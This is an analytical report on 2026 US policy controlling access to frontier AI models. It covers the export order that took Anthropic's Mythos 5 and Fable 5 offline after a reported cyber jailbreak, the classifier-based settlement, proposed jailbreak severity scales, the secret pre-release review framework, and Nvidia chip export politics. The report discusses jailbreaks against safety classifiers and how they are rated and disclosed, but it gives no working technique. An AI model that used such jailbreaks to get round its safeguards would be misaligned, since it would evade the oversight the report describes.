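Some observers suspected that the administration was using the order to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a supply-chain risk, the first US business to be given that label. Sacks had accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulation that suited it. The June order named only Anthropic and came within days of its filing for a stock market listing. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether this was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

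The evidence supports little beyond what Ball said. It consists of motive and timing, and Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. The finding came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from damaging it. The NSA reportedly wanted controls because the list of Mythos users was growing. The commitments Anthropic published at the end of the affair contain nothing about military use. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside the president at the G7 summit that month.

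Bad relations probably mattered in a less dramatic way, because Anthropic was asking officials to trust its judgment that the flaw was minor, and many of them no longer did. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the flaw.

The order also gave the government leverage, whether or not anyone planned it. One person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. Anthropic could not sell its best models until officials were satisfied, so officials could ask for promises about models that did not yet exist.

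### The talks and the settlement

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build. On Thursday 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore the models and develop a joint framework for judging when a future jailbreak posed a serious danger.

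On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5, the less protected model, to a set of approved US organizations, while Fable 5, with all its classifiers, stayed offline. Officials could check a short list of named users but not the general public.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the June controls on both models. He cited a BIS evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, with the big cloud platforms to follow. But Mythos 5 stayed with the approved US organizations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported. Some foreign partners that had been using Mythos before June were therefore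 still worse off after the government lifted the order.

The most visible change to Fable 5 was a new classifier. Anthropic trained it to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report and said that it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure does not show how well Fable 5 would resist a new technique. When the classifier blocks a request, the model tells the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday programming, so the settlement inconvenienced customers too.

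Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary of their view is accurate, it is awkward for Commerce, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick sent his letter. Commerce could answer that even strong safeguards may be too weak for a model with Mythos's abilities.

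Anthropic also made four commitments. It will give designated government partners earlier access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will quickly notify them of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication. It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It will help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years.

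In a letter of 30 June seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's agreement to work on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told the reporters that there now appeared to be a process for US models, but he wondered how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker guardrails.

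### How a private finding became a worldwide order

Nobody outside a few companies and government offices could have predicted the date of the order, because the evidence that prompted it was private. Outsiders could have seen some of the conditions that made officials receptive. Davies had posted about AISI's jailbreak, Anthropic had advertised the dangers of its own model, and the company's dispute with the Pentagon was in court.

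Officials then took about a day to decide how serious the finding was, with no interagency review and no agreed scale for measuring it. An official who underestimates a flaw may have to answer for a cyberattack, while overestimating it first hurts the company and its customers. This pressure is likely to make officials lean toward acting, especially when several companies call within hours to warn them.

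The order was much broader than the stated fear, partly because a narrower one would have achieved little. Anthropic already prohibited use from China, so a ban on Chinese users would have done almost nothing more to stop someone who hid their location. Lutnick's order instead covered all foreign nationals, and because Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans, it in effect applied to everyone.

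That breadth helps to explain why the order lasted only 18 days. American customers had lost the models along with foreign ones, security leaders were protesting, allied governments were complaining, and a customer with staff in Canada had sued. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Both sides wanted a settlement, and officials needed a reason they could give for changing course. They could cite the classifier as a fix for the reported flaw, the approved list as a record of who was using Mythos 5, and Anthropic's promises about what would happen next. Officials dropped their demand for a model that nobody could jailbreak, which Anthropic could never have met.

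One case is not enough to tell how often events will take this course. The next company may give in during the first phone call, and the public might never hear of the finding. The order may also discourage AI labs from being open with the government about their models, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

On the day the order ended, Anthropic proposed the missing scale for rating jailbreaks and said it was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) reported that a fuller draft followed within days. The draft has five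 levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Scorers rate a jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published jailbreak gets full marks for discoverability, and one that specialists took months to find and have kept secret gets zero.

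The scores add up to a provisional level. Scorers may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or the model has revealed a new and critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the process and makes the finding CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to use.

Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that came to light in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw. By the same rule, if Anthropic's tests in the June case were right and weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero and the finding that took Fable 5 offline would have rated CJS-0.

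That result is convenient for the company that wrote the scale. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes the jailbreak as minor, as Anthropic does, but presents the proposal as a bid to set rules for the whole industry. The principle behind capability gain is still sound, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The harder problem is deciding who should compare the models, since a developer that scores its own jailbreaks has a strong reason to find that other models give the same help.

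Hayum's proposal for CNAS, published four days before Anthropic's, would give that job to the government. CAISI and the NSA would receive each new report, reproduce the attack, try it on models from several companies and assess the risk. Hayum also suggested four criteria. Two of them, how widely a jailbreak works and how easily others can get it, resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. The third is how dangerous the unlocked content is. The fourth, depth, has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft. It separates jailbreaks that work for a single answer from those that last through a conversation or a long autonomous task. AISI's jailbreak sometimes worked over several steps, so on that criterion it would have looked more worrying than one that produced a single bad answer.

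In the meantime, Anthropic announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock and opened a program for outside researchers who find cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. The program does not pay researchers, but they may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same flaw to other developers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* calls the program unusually transparent but narrow, since it leaves out jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The article adds that most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs altogether.

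By early November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, had released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Its four factors are nearly the same as those in Anthropic's draft, with slightly different names. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two documents "strikingly similar", though the publication could not confirm that Anthropic's draft was the source.

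The Forum scores each factor from zero to three and groups the factors into severity and likelihood, which together give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. A capability gain score of three means that the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as it would with no safeguards. The baseline rises as other models improve, so the same jailbreak can score lower in later years.

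The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework until then. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework is meant to help developers identify the most serious flaws and fix them first. A government that adopted it would still have to decide what score justifies taking a model away from its users, and whether to accept a score the developer calculated itself.

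## How the White House came to review models and choose their first users

During 2026 it was often unclear which official would decide how to respond to a jailbreak's score, whoever had rated it. In April Anthropic decided for itself who could use Mythos. On 2 June President Trump put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of reviewing such models. Ten days later Commerce, which had only an advisory role in that review, issued the order that took two models offline. By November the Treasury and the National Security Council were writing an export rule that Commerce then published.

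### The companies' own lists

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, which Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, describes as a $100 million coalition for cyber readiness. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever has it first, so a staged release is meant to give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers can search them. To explain why this head start matters, Lee quotes Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, as saying that intruders used to need days to get from a break-in to a company's most valuable data, and with AI they need minutes.

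According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, the companies running Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak picked the members, often from their large business customers. Starting with big firms can make sense because a flaw in widely used software exposes everyone who runs it. But members also get a commercial advantage, and a small hospital with old software has to wait for someone else to find the flaws in it.

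Officials soon wanted a say in these lists, as their quarrel with Anthropic over the extra Mythos users showed. But no published rule gave them that role in the spring.

### An order called off and then signed

In May the White House drafted an executive order on frontier models. Under the draft, developers could choose to share a new model with the government for up to 90 days before its release, and agencies would set up a clearinghouse for software flaws in critical infrastructure. The draft had no penalties and expressly ruled out licensing. Trump was to sign it on 21 May. Hours before the ceremony David Sacks, who had left as White House AI czar, phoned to relay the industry's objections, and the White House cancelled the signing.

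Lee concluded on 29 May that the administration's permissive attitude had survived Mythos. Trump signed an order four days later. Lee had the facts right and drew a natural conclusion from them, but a cancellation that took one phone call was not strong evidence of what the administration would do the following week.

The signed version was close to the draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, found two notable differences. The government's period of access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The White House also added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult.

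### What the June order asks of developers

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with frontier models. Trump gave the work to the Treasury Secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had 60 days and had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary.

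Before June, the Commerce Department tested models. Its standards institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the new order, the Treasury and the security agencies led, and Commerce advised.

Agencies first had to decide which models to review. They had to develop a classified set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model crosses that threshold, after consulting other officials. Because only hacking ability counts, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at cyberattacks would not qualify under the text as written.

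A developer could check its own records against the computing threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule before it trained anything. But nobody outside government can run the NSA's tests, so a developer has to ask whether its model is covered, and the order provides for such requests.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It would let them give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to select those partners. The order leaves open who decides if developers and officials disagree about a partner.

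The order places the 30-day period before the first outside partners get the model, though summaries often describe it as a review before public release, as Mondaq (2026) does. The order sets no time limit on the next stage, when partners have the model but the public does not, and makes no official responsible for ending it. OpenAI's next model spent most of two weeks in that stage.

Nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to a sentence in the section that officials and critics have argued over ever since. That sentence applies only to Section 3 and does not restrict powers that come from other laws, and Section 5 expressly preserves every department's legal authority. So when Commerce used export law against Anthropic ten days later, it contradicted the impression the order had given but did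 not breach its terms. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so if officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue them under the order over the extra 15.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out other gaps in July. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and 30 days could be too short to find the risks. It also warned that the review would put sensitive details of several companies' best models on federal systems, which would attract attackers.

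### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, five weeks before the framework was completed. The company had already shown the government its plans and the models' abilities. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

Accounts of the government's role differ. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, says the government vetted the partners, while OpenAI said only that it shared their names with the government. Officials who receive a list can object to it, and OpenAI may have dropped names before sending it. OpenAI also said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default".

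On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. The restriction had lasted 12 days.

OpenAI's preview began on the day that approved organizations regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was under a binding order, while OpenAI had agreed to a request, but the effect on businesses was much the same. They could use either model only if they were on a list that officials had seen.

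De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that officials had published no criteria or timelines for the review in those weeks. She found no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the labs' likely judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

CNBC's report of 17 July covered more than one launch. According to Constantin, it said that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their Glasswing and Daybreak partners, under a program called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary and denied that it approves releases. That denial did not contradict the sources' claim, which was about who receives the models. The June order had already announced that officials would help select the first users, so the report's news was mainly that the officials' choices were prevailing.

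### The framework that officials kept to themselves

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. Two days later the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

On 4 August officials told a handful of technology firms that they would not publish the document but would hold a public event that month to promote it, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Some in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons.

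Outsiders know the framework's contents through leaks. Three people connected to the order spoke to Axios, and *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, relays their account. By their account, the framework applies to closed models and exempts open ones. Developers keep a model under review in a secure environment, and their own employees have limited use of it for 30 days. This information is second-hand, and at least one detail is disputed. Blaze Media reports that the framework itself is classified, while Constantin reports that only the tests and thresholds are.

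If the exemption for open models is real, the review exempts the models that no government can recall after release and applies to the developers whose models the government can most easily switch off later. A developer could in principle avoid the review by publishing its weights, but few are likely to do so for that reason because they would be giving away their most valuable product.

De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy. Export controls offer a good precedent for her view: for decades the US government published the encryption key length or chip performance at which controls began, but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government ran its tests. She suggests screening AI models by a public standard, based on computing power or certain abilities, while keeping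 the detailed tests secret. Officials could reply that a published list of hacking abilities would show rivals what the United States fears most, or tempt developers to keep their models just below the published limits. A simple measure of computing power would avoid most of that problem, though it would also catch models with little hacking ability.

In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their complaint that secrecy favors the largest labs. Officials had previewed the text with selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed open questions about it in the online journal Lawfare, and it does not seem to have been released by early December.

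One of those questions is whether a developer in the program may share its model with foreign governments. The order does not mention them, but its phrase "trusted partners" is not limited to Americans. On a natural reading, a foreign testing agency would count as a partner, so it would have to wait until the US government had finished and might need US consent. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, depends on getting models early. Officials' actions so far do not settle the question. They approved many overseas organizations for Mythos in the spring, but admitted only American ones when they reopened access in late June.

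### Is it licensing in fact?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes his fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 2026). He grants that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps add up to one. The president promised no licensing, and within two weeks his Commerce Department forced two models off the market. Two weeks after that, a rival company held back its own model at the government's request and released it fully only after officials agreed. Officials now set the standard a model has to meet, help choose its first users and influence when everyone else gets it. Congress has passed no law that explicitly gives them this power.

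Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that agrees with Conner on little else about regulation, uses the same label. He told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

The government calls the program voluntary, and on paper it is. Under a licensing law, a company must apply and commits an offense if it proceeds without approval, whereas a developer that ignored the June framework would break no law. But Commerce can create such an offense whenever it likes by sending the developer a letter, as it showed with Anthropic. Both sides can therefore be right about the documents while disagreeing about what would happen to a company that refused.

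Nobody outside knows what would happen if a developer refused a request, because there has been no public case of a refusal since June. Conner infers from the timing that the order against Anthropic influenced OpenAI. This is plausible, since Altman plainly did not want the delay and OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. But OpenAI had other reasons to agree, including a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, and it may have shared some of the officials' worries. Officials allowed the model's release after 12 days, which suggests they did not want to keep hold of it.

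On this evidence, the licensing label fits a few companies. Officials can delay the launch of the most capable closed models and influence the list of first users, which are the main things a licensing authority does. If the leaks are right, the label does not fit developers of open models. It also fits smaller firms badly, since they have not seen the terms on which they might apply.

An ordinary license would at least be easier to predict. Applicants for an export license can read the regulations, find out which review policy applies to them and see how officials decided comparable cases. De Mooy contrasts a governance process, which has published thresholds and deadlines, with a "reservation of discretion", which depends on relationships and often on politics. When officials have that discretion, a developer may best predict its next review from how well it gets on with the people in charge.

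Conner also worries about abuse. Officials could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and turn down the Democratic one, or hold back a company's model while a competitor in which the president's family had invested went ahead. He does not claim that either has happened, but argues that under secret rules nobody could tell. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

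### A change of president, and a change of mind

A new government is the clearest political cause of a change in the rules. On 8 May 2025, a week before the main requirements of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule were due to take effect, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Trump's officials had signaled they would repeal it and replace it with something simpler. It added that they had apparently not made a final decision. Exporters could have guessed the direction from the election result six months earlier, but with a week to go they still did not know whether they would have to comply.

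It is easier to predict how a new president will treat his predecessor's rules than what he will do himself. Less than 17 months after revoking Biden's executive order on AI, Trump signed one of his own that, according to the Congressional Research Service, assigned some similar tasks. Biden's officials emphasized the safety of AI systems, such as whether they act on human values, while Trump's emphasized security against attack. But Conner argues that the system Trump has built is much larger than the two main kinds of regulation in Biden's order. Trump's stated views on regulation had not changed, and the June order opens with the same sentence about refusing to "stifle" innovation, but Anthropic had built Mythos in the meantime.

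The same officials can also pursue conflicting aims. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to spread American AI "throughout the world", and the administration created a program to promote exports of everything from chips to finished models. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) argues that the June order severely damaged this strategy by giving foreign governments a strong reason to want AI of their own. Officials still held the export goal when they cut off foreign users, and they returned to it within weeks. An analyst who read only one of the two documents would have failed to foresee either the ban or its early end.

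These aims have different supporters inside government, so much depends on who is handling the matter that week. In May, a former adviser whom the industry listened to stopped a modest order for 12 days. In June, officials who feared the models would be diverted to foreign spies prevailed for 18 days.

### The September accord

By September the White House seemed to be moving the other way again. On the 29th Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised to run internal controls during training and deployment, to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from hacking. An internal team and an independent outside auditor will each check that the controls work, and an independent committee of the board will receive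 both sets of reports.

Trump called this self-policing and described the accord, which has no enforcement mechanism, as "morally binding". It does not set rules on who may use a model, but it is a rival approach to the same danger. Under the June framework the government tests a model before outsiders get it, whereas the accord has companies hire their own auditors and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Biden had also obtained voluntary safety promises from AI companies, in July and September 2023, but they did not prevent Trump from starting again.

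Not everyone in the administration took the light approach. In the same weeks, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that he also warned against letting companies use safety fears to win rules that keep competitors out. His warning is an argument against licensing, and the companies he was investigating are the ones that would hold the licenses.

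The accord became more specific on 3 December, when members of the administration met representatives of the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX). The White House announced deadlines for the companies (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Four weeks is a short time to hire an auditor for a job with few established methods. A company that misses a deadline faces no known penalty, though outsiders will be able to see whether it made the December announcement.

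### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced an interagency task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Ferguson and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would head it. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

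Hardly any of the task force's four leaders had a named part in the June review. Section 3 of the order does not mention the director of national intelligence or the FTC, and the Treasury, which leads the review, has nobody among the four. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he has a channel to the official who decides which models are covered. The task force has no announced power to approve models or users. Its job is to coordinate policy and consult companies, consumers, religious groups and others.

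The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). In its first message to the labs, it told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The report on AI's risks and opportunities is due after 120 days, which is 1 February 2027 if the count began with Trump's announcement, or around 12 February if it began with the charter.

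At a meeting on 12 November, Michael spoke of progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks without fear of legal trouble. Reporting standards could later affect access, because officials would learn of dangerous flaws through a regular channel and depend less on phone calls from competitors or investors. They would probably also hear of more flaws, and each could become a reason to restrict a model.

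### Who wrote the November rule

In its press release about the November rule on remote access to chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for defense and foreign policy. The bureau is responsible for export regulations, and agencies do not usually disclaim authorship of their own rules.

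WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that departments were split over whether to issue the rule at all. Some of the history fits. The bureau had backed the remote access bill in Congress, apparently because its officials thought they needed new authority. If so, the Treasury and the Council made it do by regulation what it had wanted Congress to authorize first. But the press release does not explain the wording, and its drafters may only have wanted to show that the White House supported the rule. WilmerHale also cites no one who took part in the argument.

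Either way, the wording shows that the Treasury held some of the power. It had led the response to Mythos, was listed first among those in charge of the June framework, and had formed the clearinghouse for software flaws, and now it had helped to write a chip rule. Anyone who tried to predict that rule from the bureau's statements alone would have been watching the wrong office for part of the year. The same may be true of changes to the rule after the comment period, and the Treasury's role gives companies a reason to take their objections there as well as to Commerce.

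### The elections of November 2026

Twelve days before the bureau released the rule, Democrats won both houses of Congress. They took at least 54 Senate seats, with two races undecided the next morning, and gained at least 30 in the House, according to The Tribune's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*. Trump has never before faced a Congress in which Democrats controlled both chambers.

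Morrison Foerster notes that the rule appeared amid predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration handles the diversion of chips to China. There is little evidence that officials hurried it out to get ahead of the new majority, since Commerce had promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule by the end of September, well before anyone voted.

The new Congress meets in January 2027, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026) expects it to start with hearings and demands for documents. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to tell Congress of safety incidents within 48 hours, so the companies may soon be reporting the same events to two branches of government that do not trust each other. Passing new laws will be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto what passes. Even if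 every Democrat agreed, a bill would need four to six Republican votes to reach 60. National Law Review considers bipartisan measures, such as chip export controls, the most likely to pass.

After the elections, the president keeps the June order, the framework and the power to send letters until January 2029. But his opponents gained the power to issue subpoenas, so their committee chairs will be able to demand the unpublished framework without Republican consent. The classified tests and thresholds behind it may remain secret.

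## How commercial interests tighten and loosen the rules

On 1 and 2 December 2026, members of two House committees interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel, Tim Teter, about the company's sales to China, without waiting for the change of majority. The interviews added to the fullest public record of a company trying to change an access rule. Nvidia has mostly pressed for looser limits, because it wants to sell chips. Business pressure can also tighten a rule. Amazon's report on Fable 5 set off the June order, and a company may gain when the government holds back a competitor.

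### The H20 and the government's share

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) explains that Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall within the US limits on sales to China. BIS required a license for it anyway, in a letter of 9 April 2025, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. According to National Law Review, the only public record of that letter is Nvidia's filing to investors. In July officials reversed the decision without publishing anything. Neither change appeared in the Federal Register, so a compliance officer who read only that would have missed both.

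Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied officials to ease the controls. He also agreed to give the government 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. This made the next move by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) harder to predict, because outsiders now had to consider what a company might offer as well as what its chip could do. If the H20 threatened national security in April, a payment did not make it any safer in July, though officials may have had other reasons to reassess the danger.

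### The H200: approvals and deliveries

In December 2025, some weeks after meeting President Xi, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, which must pass through the United States for inspection before going to China. The government collects a 25 percent import duty on the way, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. This detour lets the government collect the money legally, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a duty on chips entering the country is easier to defend legally than a share of the revenue from chips leaving it.

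BIS published the detailed rule on 15 January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to US customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American buyers. The last condition meant that a rule loosening China's access also protected US cloud companies and AI labs that compete for the same scarce chips.

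Officials then approved far more chips than China received. In May, Engadget reported that ten Chinese firms could each buy up to 75,000 H200s but that Nvidia had not delivered any. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee later disclosed that the government had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Any estimate of the computing power China had gained by the summer would have been far too high if it was based on the approvals.

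Sales picked up in the autumn, when Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of its revenue. According to Financial Express, that figure covers the whole Hopper generation of chips and Nvidia did not break it down, though some outlets described it all as H200 revenue. Reuters reported in early November that around 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

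Those two figures are hard to reconcile. If Nvidia had counted all 600,000 chips as sold that quarter, it would have earned at most $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the usual price. Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of them as sold, or else one of the figures is misleading. The government's financial stake appears to have been small. Even if the 25 percent duty had applied to the full $2.4 billion, it would have raised about $600 million that quarter.

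Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. US officials have linked her to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. The government still allowed the sales, and three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in the policy on the H200, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

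Nvidia's own position was no more stable. On the day of Kress's announcement, the company's chairman said the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). About a week later Huang was back as chief executive, after Trump had lobbied the company to reinstate him, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Huang was Nvidia's most prominent advocate of sales to China, but his return does not mean shipments will resume.

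### The case for selling and the case against

Huang argues that foreign customers who buy American chips stay dependent on American technology, and that their money pays for the research that keeps US companies ahead, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia lawyer says alleged Chinese spy sought job at chipmaker*. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler made a similar case for the January rule, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tom's Hardware reports that officials also worried that the bans were speeding up China's own chip industry, above all Huawei's Ascend line.

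Critics in both parties reply that the chips will strengthen a rival's AI and could help its military. They want to limit Chinese labs' computing power to preserve the American lead. They can point to the approvals of thousands of chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing. Reuters also reported that a Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought H200s in October although it was on a US blacklist.

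The argument about dependence rests on a guess about what Chinese companies would buy if they could. Beijing has restricted H200 imports to push its companies towards domestic chips, which suggests that Chinese officials also think American chips would hold back their own industry. But this weakens Huang's case, because Beijing can let in the chips its labs need most and block the rest. Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each by November. If Beijing keeps managing imports like this, the United States will supply computing power without creating much of the dependence it hoped for.

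The revenue argument was stronger in April 2025, when Nvidia had to write off billions. By late 2026 the company could sell almost everything it made. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule on remote access would cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress answered that the rule would not affect total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. She was speaking to investors and had an incentive to reassure them. But if she was right, Nvidia can earn the same money for research by selling the chips it cannot sell to China elsewhere, at least while the shortage lasts.

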